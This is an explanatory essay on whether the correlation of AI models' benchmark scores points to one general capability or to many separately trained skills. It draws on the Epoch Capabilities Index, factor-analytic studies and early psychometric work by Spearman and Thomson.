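# Correlated benchmark scores as evidence for a general capability in AI models

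## The charge of narrow skills and the reply from correlated scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to show what a new AI model can do. Some benchmarks test graduate-level science, while others test competition mathematics or the repair of faults in real software. Researchers who compare many models across many benchmarks find that a model that does well on one tends to do well on the others. The correlation is strong enough that a single number per model can summarize all the scores with fairly little loss of information. Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in AI, publishes such a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

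Researchers disagree about what the correlation between benchmark scores means, and the disagreement matters in practice. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same as capabilities, while users and policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics and care little about any particular mathematics benchmark. A sceptic can accept every published score and still doubt that the ability extends beyond the tests.

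### The charge

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded Safe Superintelligence, voiced this doubt in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Patel had remarked that the models seem smarter than their economic impact would imply. Sutskever agreed and called this one of the very confusing things about them. He said they do well on hard "evals", or tests, yet their economic impact "seems to be dramatically behind". In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug in a program, and the fix introduces a second bug. When the user points out the second bug, the next fix brings back the first.

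Sutskever had two possible explanations. The one he called more whimsical is that reinforcement learning (RL) makes models too single-minded. The other is about how developers choose training tasks. In pre-training, when a model first learns from an enormous body of text, developers hardly need to choose their data because they use all of it, but in RL they do have to choose. The model receives a problem and takes perhaps thousands of actions or reasoning steps to produce a solution. A grader scores the solution, and that score becomes the training signal for every step. An RL environment is a simulated task of this kind with an automatic or rubric-based grader. From what Sutskever hears, all the companies have teams that keep producing new environments. These teams could build almost anything, but they take inspiration from the evals because they want the model to look good on release day.

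He hedged this, saying that it "could explain a lot of what's going on" and that he thinks it happens "inadvertently". Training on test-like tasks would do no harm if the resulting skill carried over to everything else, so Sutskever added a second claim, that the models' ability to generalise is inadequate. Later in the interview he said the most fundamental point was that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

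An analogy shows how the two claims can both be true. One student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves all the problems, memorises all the techniques and becomes one of the best. Another practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever compared the models to the first, but with even more drilling, since developers collect every competition problem there is and then generate variations on them. Patel suggested that developers could either widen the range of training environments to include taste and judgement as well as contest problems, or look for a way of training in which learning one thing improves performance on another.

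Sutskever is well placed to observe this, but part of his account is hearsay, and he gave no measurements. He added that nobody yet understands what the gap between test results and real-world performance consists of. Still, the charge is specific enough to examine. It holds that models have acquired eval-shaped skills, which raise scores on tests and test-like tasks but carry over poorly to other work. A thought experiment from shash42, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, makes the idea somewhat more precise. It supposes that a model is trained on samples similar to a benchmark until it scores 90%, and asks what the model still could not do. The more it still could not do, the more eval-shaped the skill.

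### The reply in three steps

The correlation between benchmarks suggests an answer. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. If training had given models only narrow skills, it would have raised some benchmark scores and left others behind.
2. Scores on diverse benchmarks rise and fall together from model to model.
3. So the skills that models have acquired are not narrow.

No one is clearly identified with this argument, but Ethan Mollick comes close to making it in One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, also from November 2025. He first lists problems with benchmarks (public answer keys, errors in the questions, a trivia item about a live album by Cheap Trick), then argues that benchmarks taken together "appear to measure some underlying ability factor". He adds that tests of AI on professional tasks across industries suggest that the increase in scores translates into actual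 ability. But he was not answering Sutskever, and he concedes that the few robust benchmarks concentrate on mathematics, science, reasoning and coding, with very few options for measuring writing, business advice or empathy.

Step 2 is an empirical claim with good support, so long as "diverse" means diverse among existing benchmarks. The disputed steps are 1 and 3.

Step 1 seems safe for a developer with a single target, but not for one with many. AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Epoch AI likewise warns that highly specialised models may receive low ECI scores despite being very capable in their own domain. But a company that trains separately for mathematics, coding, science questions and office software can raise all of those scores, even though each skill may be as narrow as AlphaGo's. The spending on RL environments makes this a realistic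 possibility.

Step 3 moves from a fact about tests to a claim about work outside them, which requires the benchmarks to resemble that work at least as much as they resemble each other. Kearns argues, about measurement in general, that two mathematics benchmarks ought to agree with each other more than either agrees with a test of geography or history trivia. If all the tests agree equally, it is hard to show that the mathematics benchmarks measure anything mathematical, as opposed to a general "benchmark performance" attribute. The reply relies on strong agreement across all the benchmarks, but a sceptic would expect the same agreement if models had become good at benchmarks.

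### Correlation and the positive manifold

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. To compute the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, r, between two benchmarks, one converts each model's score to the number of standard deviations above or below that benchmark's average, multiplies the model's two values, and averages the products over all models. The value of r lies between −1 and +1. It is +1 if the scores fall on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

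A correlation depends on how models score relative to each other, not on the level of their scores. If test-like training added 20 points to every model's score on every benchmark without any gain in useful ability, all the correlations would stay the same. The reply therefore does not answer a version of the charge in which the tests overstate every model's ability equally.

Rank correlation is the ordinary correlation computed on models' ranks instead of their scores. Suppose three models score 20, 50 and 90 on an easy test and 1, 3 and 60 on a hard one. The order is identical, so the rank correlation is 1, while the ordinary correlation is 0.92 because the points do not lie on a straight line. Epoch AI uses ranks because scores flatten out as models approach a benchmark's ceiling, which makes the relation between benchmarks nonlinear. Its median rank correlation over all pairs of benchmarks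 is 0.73. Its main summary gives a median of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning, other) and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, but a methods note swaps these two values. Epoch AI also gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another.

Pairs of benchmarks often have few models in common. Epoch AI required only five per pair, and with five models an ordinary correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level. The consistency of the correlations across the whole table is therefore stronger evidence than any single correlation.

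Psychologists call a table of correlations a positive manifold when every pair of tests in it correlates positively. Krakauer (2026) applies this definition to language models in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. In his data, all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks are positive, ranging from 0.42 to 0.96. The definition sets no minimum strength, so a correlation of 0.04 between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge, from another of his comparisons, also counts as positive.

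### Components, factors and loadings

Principal component analysis (PCA) condenses such a table. To make the tests comparable, the analyst first rescales each so that its variance, the usual measure of spread, equals 1. The total variance of k tests is then k. A component is a weighted sum of the test scores, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The first principal component is the weighted sum that varies most from model to model. The second varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A component's variance is called its eigenvalue, and dividing it by k gives the component's share of the total variance.

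The simplest case can be done by hand. Let four tests all correlate with one another at 0.73, Epoch AI's median. Nothing distinguishes the tests, so the best weights are equal, and since their squares must add up to 1, each weight is ½. The variance of the weighted sum is the sum of all sixteen entries in the correlation table, each multiplied by ½ × ½. Four entries are 1 (each test with itself) and twelve are 0.73, which gives ¼ × (4 + 12 × 0.73) = 3.19. Out of a total of 4, that is 80%. The three remaining components have 0.27 each. For k tests that all correlate at r, the share of the first component is

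(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

and a few values show how it behaves.

| Correlation between all pairs | 4 tests | 10 tests | 40 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 0.30 | 48% | 37% | 32% |
| 0.73 | 80% | 76% | 74% |

A small battery of tests inflates the first component's share of the variance. That share is already a quarter with four unrelated tests and almost half with four weakly related ones. A share of 80% from four benchmarks can therefore reflect the same degree of agreement as 74% from forty, so comparing percentages across studies requires knowing how many benchmarks each one used.

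Real tables are less regular than this one. For *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI ran a PCA on the data behind its index, and the first component explained about half the variance. Many scores were missing from that data set, and Epoch AI filled them in with estimates based on similar cases, so it differs from the more complete set behind the 0.73. The first component's weights were all positive and fairly similar, which makes it close to a plain average of the scores. They ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

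Factor analysis separates the part of each score that a test shares with others from the part specific to that test, whereas PCA summarizes all the variance together, including each test's quirks and errors. Kearns gives the basic form as x = Lf + e, where x is the list of a model's observed scores, f holds its values on one or more unobserved factors, L contains the loadings, and e is the remainder, which includes effects such as that of a confusingly worded question. A loading measures how strongly a test depends on a factor. In the example above, a single factor with a loading of 0.854 on every test reproduces the table exactly, because the predicted correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings, and 0.854 × 0.854 = 0.73. The factor accounts for 73% of the variance, and the other 27% is specific to individual tests. PCA's first component accounted for 80% in the same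 table because it also included some of the test-specific variance.

Exploratory factor analysis estimates every loading freely. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher fixes some loadings at zero beforehand to test a hypothesis about which tests belong together.

Published loadings are not always comparable, because authors also use the word for the weights in a PCA. Krakauer reports loadings of this kind, between 0.44 and 0.46 for five benchmarks. The squares of these weights must add up to 1, so five equal weights would each be 0.447, and Krakauer's values are not low. In factor analysis with a single factor, a loading is the correlation between a test and the factor and can go up to 1. On that scale, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that ten benchmarks all load above 0.76 on one factor, which accounts for 75% of the variance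 across 156 models.

### How many factors to keep

Every PCA yields as many components as there are tests, and even random numbers will produce a largest one. An old rule of thumb keeps the components with an eigenvalue above 1, because a component with a smaller eigenvalue carries less variance than a single test. This rule keeps too many components when there are few models, since chance alone will push some eigenvalues above 1. Parallel analysis, which Horn proposed in 1965, sets the threshold by simulation. The analyst generates many random data sets with the same number of models and tests, or repeatedly shuffles each test's scores among the models to break any link between tests. The analyst then computes the eigenvalues each time and keeps only the real components whose eigenvalues are larger than those of their random counterparts.

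*AGC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of creative ability, scores 83 models in six domains. The first eigenvalue is 4.89, or 81.5% of the total of 6. In 1,000 random tables of the same shape, the first eigenvalue was below 1.53 in 95% of cases. The real value is more than three times that, so there is little doubt that the six domains share something. In Epoch AI's analysis, the first component was also far above the random level, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

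Passing this test shows that the agreement is too strong to be due to sampling chance, but not what causes it.

### A pattern and its possible causes

The British psychologist Charles Spearman faced the same question in early research on general intelligence. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared boys' class rankings in classics, French, English and mathematics at a preparatory school with their musical ability and their skill at telling two nearly identical tones apart. All fifteen pairs correlated positively, from 0.83 for classics and French down to 0.40 for music and pitch. Classics had the highest correlation with nearly every other measure, and music and pitch had some of the lowest, as expected if one factor underlies all six measures and each depends on it to a different degree. The samples were small, and he based one of his chief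 correlations on 22 pupils. He adjusted the class rankings for age, since older boys tend to rank higher in everything. Comparisons of AI models need similar care, because newer models tend to score higher on everything.

Spearman concluded that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)". His wording leaves open whether there is one function or several, and he postponed discussing what the function is. According to Science News' *Essence of g*, he later came to see his general factor, g, as more than a statistic and thought it tapped into a "mental energy".

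The problem is that step from a pattern to its cause. Krakauer separates psychometric g, the first component of a battery of tests, from psychological g, a single capacity that explains why the tests correlate. For AI models, the corresponding terms are general factor, the statistical dimension that accounts for most of the variance the tests share, and general capability, a single underlying ability that is supposed to cause the general factor. A short computation on a table of scores can establish that there is a general factor, but a general capability is a hypothesis about how the models work, and other hypotheses can explain the same scores.

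Psychologists have had rival explanations of this kind for over a century. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that a positive manifold can arise without any general ability if each test draws on a large sample of small, independent elements and the samples overlap. If every test draws at random on 73% of a very large pool of equally important elements, two tests will on average share 73% of their elements and correlate at about 0.73. Four such tests give the same correlation table as the worked example, with the same 80% for the first component, though the model contains no general ability. According to mutualism, another rival explanation, separate abilities strengthen one another as a person develops and so come to correlate.

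Krakauer lists several complications that AI models add. The models train on overlapping text. They are not independent draws from a population, since developers build each one to improve on its predecessors. Laboratories also optimise against known benchmarks, a feedback loop that ordinary psychological testing lacks. This last complication is very nearly Sutskever's charge, and Krakauer treats it as a possible source of the same correlation that is used to answer Sutskever.

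There are three possible explanations for the correlation. The first is that a general capability drives all the scores. Epoch AI calls this the "deep" world, in which developers can only raise that one ability, and doing so improves the model at everything. The second is that models have many unrelated skills, and the scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each separately. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" world and acknowledges that, to a first approximation, benchmark scores look the same in both worlds. The third is that the tests may be so similar in content and format that they all miss the same things. The *ADELE technical blog* makes a similar objection. It attributes findings of only a few underlying abilities partly to benchmark sets that lack coverage and diversity, and cites as an example Epoch AI's analysis, which used mostly reasoning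 and mathematics benchmarks.

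## The case that one general capability explains the scores

If developers could raise only one underlying ability, models would differ mainly in how much of it they had, and tests in any subject would rank them in much the same order. If models instead had separate narrow skills, two coding benchmarks would still rank them similarly because both test the same skill, but coding scores would correlate only weakly with mathematics scores.

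The correlations fit a single ability better than several separate ones. In Epoch AI's summary, which covers 17 benchmarks (136 pairs), the median rank correlation falls only from 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category to 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The methods note gives these two values the other way around. That is almost certainly an error, because Epoch AI describes the correlations as nearly as high across categories as within them.

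By a rough calculation, separate skills explain much less of the variation in these scores than a general capability does. Suppose each score is the sum of a general part, a part common to the test's category and a part specific to the test, all uncorrelated, with variances that add up to 1. Two tests from different categories share only the general part, so its variance equals their correlation, 0.68. Two tests from the same category also share the category part, so its variance is their correlation, 0.79, minus 0.68, or 0.11. The remaining 0.21 belongs to the individual test and includes measurement error. The general part is therefore about six times as large as the category part. The category part may be somewhat larger than this estimate, because one of Epoch AI's four categories is "other", and a mixed group of tests is likely to be less correlated.

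### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI cites this agreement as its reason for building the ECI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Three of the five researchers are at Epoch AI and two are at Google DeepMind, which funded the work.

The method is close to item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each model gets one number, its capability C. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score, as a fraction between 0 and 1, is

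score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where e is about 2.718. This is the logistic curve, which is shaped like a flattened S. Take a benchmark with difficulty 140 and slope 0.1. A model at 140 scores 50%, because the exponent is zero. A model at 130 is ten points short, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + e), or 27%. A model at 150 scores 73%. Further gains in capability bring less and less: a model at 160 scores 88% and a model at 170 scores 95%. Ten points of capability are worth 23 percentage points in the middle of the curve and only seven near the top.

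The slope sets the range of capability over which a benchmark is useful for comparing models. If all the tasks on a benchmark are about equally hard, models tend to solve either most of them or few of them, and the curve is steep. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on coloured grids. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A model must gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

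Most models have taken only some of the benchmarks. The 179 models and 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used could have produced 6,802 scores, and they had 1,324, about a fifth. Models that have taken several benchmarks connect the rest. The formula also works backwards, turning a score p into a distance between model and benchmark:

C − D = (1/α) × ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 120.

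- Model A has taken only the easy benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability is 120.
- Model B has taken both. It scores 88% on the easy one, which puts it 20 points above that benchmark, at 140. It scores 27% on the hard one, which is therefore ten points above the model, at 150.
- Model C has taken only the hard benchmark and scores 73%, so its capability is 160.

Models A and C have no test in common, yet the calculation places them 40 points apart. It also predicts their missing scores, 98% for C on the easy benchmark and 5% for A on the hard one.

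Nobody knows the difficulties or slopes beforehand, so Ho and colleagues estimated all 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes together. They chose the values that minimized the total squared error between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because such models do little to connect the tests. The current index covers 41 benchmarks by Epoch AI's count. It uses the same curve, but Epoch AI now fits it with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each model as well as a best estimate. The index includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

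Linking tests in this way also lets the scale continue after a benchmark saturates, meaning that the best models have reached its ceiling. Two strong models may both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test in which a model completes a sentence by working out what it refers to. Two weak models may both score 0% on FrontierMath. A harder test can then separate the strong models, an easier one can separate the weak models, and models of intermediate ability link the tests. The method is least reliable at the top of the scale. Most models still score close to zero on the newest benchmarks, and the curve is almost flat there, so a wide range of difficulties fits the data equally well. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks.

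### The scale and the latest values

The formula uses capability and difficulty only through the difference between them, so adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would change no prediction. Doubling them all and halving every slope would also change no prediction. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero point and a unit, as with a temperature scale. Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, which gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. For the ECI, Epoch AI fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. A model at 160 is above GPT-5 by half the gap between those two models. ECI scores are not percentages and have no maximum.

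In Epoch AI's table from early September 2026, the highest value belongs to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
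| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |

The intervals of the last four models overlap almost entirely, so the index does not show which of them is the most capable, but their lead over GPT-5 is clear. On a benchmark with difficulty 150 and slope 0.1, the formula predicts a score of 50% for GPT-5 and 78% for Claude Fable 5. Since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a long chain of steps before they answer), the highest value has risen by about 14 points a year in a nearly straight line. Epoch AI does not use release dates or computing budgets in the fit, so this steady rise is not built into the method.

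### How well one number reproduces the scores

Ho and colleagues checked the fit by comparing predicted with actual scores on each benchmark. R², the share of the variance in actual scores that the predictions account for, averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. One number per model therefore explains much of the variation in scores. But the fit had already used these scores, and it adjusted a separate difficulty and slope for each benchmark to match them. Predicting scores held back from the fit would be a stronger test. The estimated capabilities also correlate with the length of the software tasks that models can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, whose data did not go into the fit.

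Epoch AI also reports the rank correlation between the ECI and each benchmark. The median is 0.90, which is high partly because the index is calculated from these benchmarks. The range, from 0.46 to 0.96, is more informative because it means at least one benchmark ranks the models quite differently from the index.

The good fit alone cannot prove that there is a single capability, because the formula assumes one. It would still return one capability per model if the scores came from two unrelated skills. Ho and colleagues write that the assumption is "of course not the case" and that they adopted it to see how far the simplest version would go. The formula's prediction errors are evidence against the assumption. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software repairs, while several Claude models do worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test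 that uses images. Google's Gemini models show roughly the reverse pattern. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things. The same contrast appears as the second component in Epoch AI's principal component analysis.

A less obvious limitation is that the fit uses each benchmark's average score and ignores how many questions the benchmark contains. If someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entered both, the same questions would have double the weight without adding any new information about the models. The weights therefore depend on how test makers group their questions, and a subject with many benchmarks has more influence on the index. Ho and colleagues say that their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. "General" in the name of the index means general across that set. They would prefer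 to use results on individual questions, but for many benchmarks nobody has published these.

The benchmarks themselves also have weaknesses. Errors in the questions can make a perfect score impossible, and results depend on the prompt, the surrounding software and how much computing time the tester allows. Epoch AI also warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do so more aggressively. That would inflate those models' values relative to the rest.

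A single capability score can be misleading for specialised models. DeepSeek Coder 33B, trained mainly on program code, and Yi-34B, a general-purpose model of almost the same size, came out on the same day in November 2023. Epoch AI's table gives the coding model 95.6 and the general one 117.0, and the credible intervals do not overlap. This gap does not show that DeepSeek Coder was worse at programming. A single score describes models that developers have trained to do everything. Developers could always build models that do not fit this pattern, which raises the question of why so few of the leading ones are like that.

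### Factor analysis of 591 models

The ECI assumes a single dimension. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, did not fix the number in advance and applied the methods that psychologists use on human test scores. In March 2024, they collected scores from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many of the 3,862 entries were slight variants of one another and would have made the sample look larger than it was, so they removed near-duplicates, leaving 591 models. Two larger samples, with looser rules for what counted as a duplicate, gave very similar results.

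The battery had 12 tests. Nine consisted of questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. The others were WinoGrande, GSM8K (school math word problems) and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, with a mean of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

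Ilić and Gignac used a standard theory of human intelligence to predict four narrower abilities beneath the general one: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading, and knowledge of particular fields. That model failed and produced negative variances, which are impossible. A model with only a single factor did not fit closely either. The model that worked had a general factor, with loadings from 0.64 to 0.96, plus one weaker factor for the reading and knowledge tests and three extra links between pairs of very similar tests. They arrived at it only after their earlier models had failed, so it needs to be confirmed on new data. The strength of the general factor is less in doubt, since it hardly depends on how one arranges the smaller factors.

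The general factor is stronger in models than in people partly because models can take longer tests. People get tired and lose concentration, which limits how long a test can be, and short tests contain more random error, which weakens correlations. Half of the 12 tests had 300 questions or more. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six tests with about 50 questions or fewer, the mean correlation fell to 0.63, still above the human figure. They also acknowledge that the battery was narrow, with nothing on spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, and that this probably inflated the general factor. Three sets of MMLU questions, on ethics and law, on health, and on miscellaneous knowledge, correlate at 0.98 or 0.99, which makes them nearly the same test. Oddly, the lowest correlation, 0.35, is between two sets of questions from MMLU's elementary mathematics section, where any theory would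 predict close agreement.

Ilić and Gignac's most important caution is that the general factor may not be intelligence, which is why they call it "artificial general ability". They use intelligence to mean the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and achievement to mean what someone has already learned. They cite the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who expected Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, to do poorly on reasoning tasks. IBM had designed that version of Watson to answer *Jeopardy!* questions. Language models have seen a great deal of material that resembles their tests, and Ilić and Gignac allow that a general factor may reflect achievement across many subjects. Pupils' marks can also correlate across subjects because some pupils study harder than others for every exam. Such broad achievement is useful, and much wider than the skill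 of Sutskever's competitive programmer, but it doesn't guarantee that a model can solve a problem unlike those it has studied.

Newer data sets show a similarly strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* used parallel analysis on its 156 models and also found a single factor. Krakauer's first component accounts for 90% of the variance in five benchmarks. If those benchmarks were all equally correlated, each pair would have a correlation of about 0.88, which is higher than in the other studies. However, only 19 models had scores on all five.

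### Predicting tests that played no part in the estimate

A general capability should predict performance on tests other than those used to estimate it. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tested this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, before the ECI existed. They gathered scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families. Base models have been pre-trained but not yet tuned to follow instructions. A family is a set of models that a developer built in much the same way at different sizes, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three together for about 97%.

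The next step was to relate these components to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training. Within each family, a model's position S on the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute C:

S ≈ θ log C + ν

The fit had an R² above 0.9. The constants θ and ν differ between families and measure how efficiently a developer's methods turn compute into capability, so two families can reach the same S with very different amounts of compute. Ruan and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve to a weighted sum of the first three components for a task outside the original eight benchmarks. The curve has the same form as the one in the ECI.

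To test whether the components could predict performance, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves on 47 weaker models and forecast the scores of 30 stronger ones. The tasks, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, involved abilities that earlier researchers had called "emergent" because they seemed to appear abruptly once models reached a certain size. With many models on one scale, scores rose along a steep but smooth curve, and the components forecast them far better than compute or model size did. Weaker models' scores on ordinary benchmarks also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model has to take many actions in sequence.

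They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 as predictions for models that did not exist yet. Four months later they checked the curves against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than any model used to fit them, and reported that the predictions held up. This is better evidence than a good fit to old scores, because the curves could not have been chosen to match the new results. Ho and colleagues later used a method that made no assumptions about compute and still found that capability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute within three generations of Llama models, though at a different rate in each.

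Ruan and colleagues worked mainly with base models, which bears directly on the dispute over narrow skills. Sutskever attributes narrow skills to reinforcement learning (RL) with tasks that developers model on the evals. Base models have not been through RL, yet their scores still correlate strongly, so RL environments cannot be the original source of the correlation. But developers now spend far more on RL, so a correlation that began with pre-training could now have a second source.

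The result is also evidence that a small number of dimensions explain the scores, and only indirectly that one does. Ruan and colleagues used three components because three usually predicted best, and the agent forecasts relied heavily on a programming test. Those forecasts were tested on only GPT-4 and Claude 2 in one collection and only GPT-4 in the other.

### From a general factor to a common cause

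A common cause is a more plausible explanation for a large general factor in language models than in most collections of skills, because of how developers build the models. Each model is a single network that uses largely the same machinery to answer a question about chemistry and to repair a program. Nearly all current models use variants of one architecture, the transformer. Developers first train them on the same objective, predicting the next piece of text, and on heavily overlapping bodies of text. A network can better predict text from every field if it learns skills that help in all of them, such as following an argument, keeping track of what a word refers to or holding on to an intermediate result.

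Scores on different tests correlate across models only if something varies from model to model and affects all the tests at once. Features that all models share cannot produce the correlation on their own. The obvious candidate for what varies is compute. Llama 2 comes close to a controlled experiment because its developer changed little except the scale, and scores in unrelated subjects rose together without anyone having to work on each subject separately.

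Yet compute is a common cause outside the model, while a general capability would be inside it. More training could improve many unrelated skills at once. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between parameter count and the general factor, with gains tapering off in larger models, so size leaves most of the variation in the factor unexplained. The case for a general capability also requires that the skills share mechanisms within the network, so that improving those mechanisms improves all the skills. Correlations between final scores cannot show this directly, because shared mechanisms and a shared supply of compute could each produce the same correlations.

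The strictest version of the idea, that a single factor produces all the correlations, can be tested. It implies that the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on that factor. If any four tests are split into two pairs, multiplying the two pairs' correlations then gives the product of all four loadings, so the result has to be the same however the tests are paired. In Ilić and Gignac's data, HellaSwag and WinoGrande correlate at 0.95 and two of the mathematics sets correlate at 0.73, which gives 0.69. Pairing each language test with a mathematics set gives 0.37 one way and 0.39 the other. With 591 models, that gap is too large to be due to chance, so the language tests share something that the mathematics tests lack.

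The version that is still defensible is that models have one large general capability and several smaller ones. Anyone could make this version fit any result by adding another small ability, so it needs to make predictions that could prove false. It implies that developers should not be able to keep raising scores in one subject by a large amount while scores in the others stay the same. The general factor should also remain when one compares only models of similar age and size. And the index should predict, at least roughly, how models rank on new tests that look nothing like the ones it came from. For example, if two models are 20 points apart on the index, and a new test has a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty midway between them, they should score about 27% and 73%. Equal scores on that test would be a single result against the idea of a general capability, but if this kept happening in field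 after field, the idea would be wrong.

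## The case that many separately trained skills rise together

Models with unrelated skills could produce the same correlations as models with one general capability. Epoch AI contrasts a deep world with a contingent one, in which abilities are "orthogonal", meaning that developers must do completely unrelated work to improve each of them.

AlphaGo is a precedent for the contingent world. Early language models fit the deep world better, because training on largely uncurated web text let them overtake specialised systems on one language task after another. Current models combine this kind of pre-training with reinforcement learning (RL) on chosen tasks, so both descriptions may be partly true of the same model.

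### Shared effort without shared skill

Suppose that several companies each have separate teams for mathematics, coding and science, and that nothing one team does helps another. The better-funded companies put more work into all three subjects. A model's score on test j, in standard deviations above or below the average, is then

score_j = E + S_j

where E is the company's overall effort, with a variance of 0.73. S_j is everything specific to that one skill, such as the company's priorities, the talent of the team and luck on the test. It has a variance of 0.27 and is unrelated to E and to the other S values. Each score has a variance of 1, and two scores have only E in common, so every pair of tests correlates at 0.73. That is Epoch AI's median.

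For example, a model with E = 1.0 and S values of 0.2 for mathematics, −0.3 for coding and 0.1 for science would score 1.2, 0.7 and 1.1. Suppose the company then hires more coding specialists, which adds 0.5 to the coding value. The coding score rises to 1.2, the same as mathematics, and the other two scores do not change.

In the deep world the equation is the same, but E is an ability inside the model and the S values are quirks of the tests. The company can raise the coding score by 0.5 only by raising E by 0.5, which takes the scores to 1.7, 1.2 and 1.6. Before the extra training, the two worlds had identical scores, correlations and principal components, so a larger table of scores would not distinguish them. To do that, someone has to train one skill and see whether the others change.

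The contingent reading requires companies to share roughly the same priorities. In this example, differences in overall effort have 2.7 times the variance of everything specific to a skill, including measurement error. If one company spent heavily on mathematics and neglected coding while a rival did the reverse, the correlation between the two subjects would fall and could even turn negative. Shared priorities are plausible because companies advertise on much the same tests. Google released Gemini 3, for example, with a table showing it ahead on nineteen diverse benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges some prominent specialised models, but thinks it fair to say that models which at least try to do everything dominate the field.

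### Thomson's dice

Psychologists reached the same impasse with human test scores. Spearman noticed that one can often arrange a table of correlations so that the values fall steadily from left to right and from top to bottom, and the columns stay in proportion. He took this "hierarchy" as proof of a general factor. He concluded that group factors, which affect some tests but not all, could not produce the pattern, but he tacitly assumed that the groups did not overlap.

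Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, dropped that assumption and tried the idea out with dice. Each test score was the total of a set of dice, and some dice counted towards more than one test. If two tests use n₁ and n₂ dice, the correlation between them is

r = (number of shared dice) / √(n₁ × n₂)

One of his tests used 20 dice and another 21, with five in common, which gives 5 / √420 = 0.24.

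The full experiment had ten tests and 145 dice. 109 of the dice counted in only one test each, and the other 36 counted in two to five, so no die affected more than half the tests. Thomson and his students threw all 145 dice 36 times to imitate a class of 36 boys. They applied Spearman's criterion, on which a value near 1 counted as proof of a general factor, and the average was 1.04. Thomson calculated that a researcher would need more than 1,000 pupils to have any hope of telling his results from those of tests with a real general factor.

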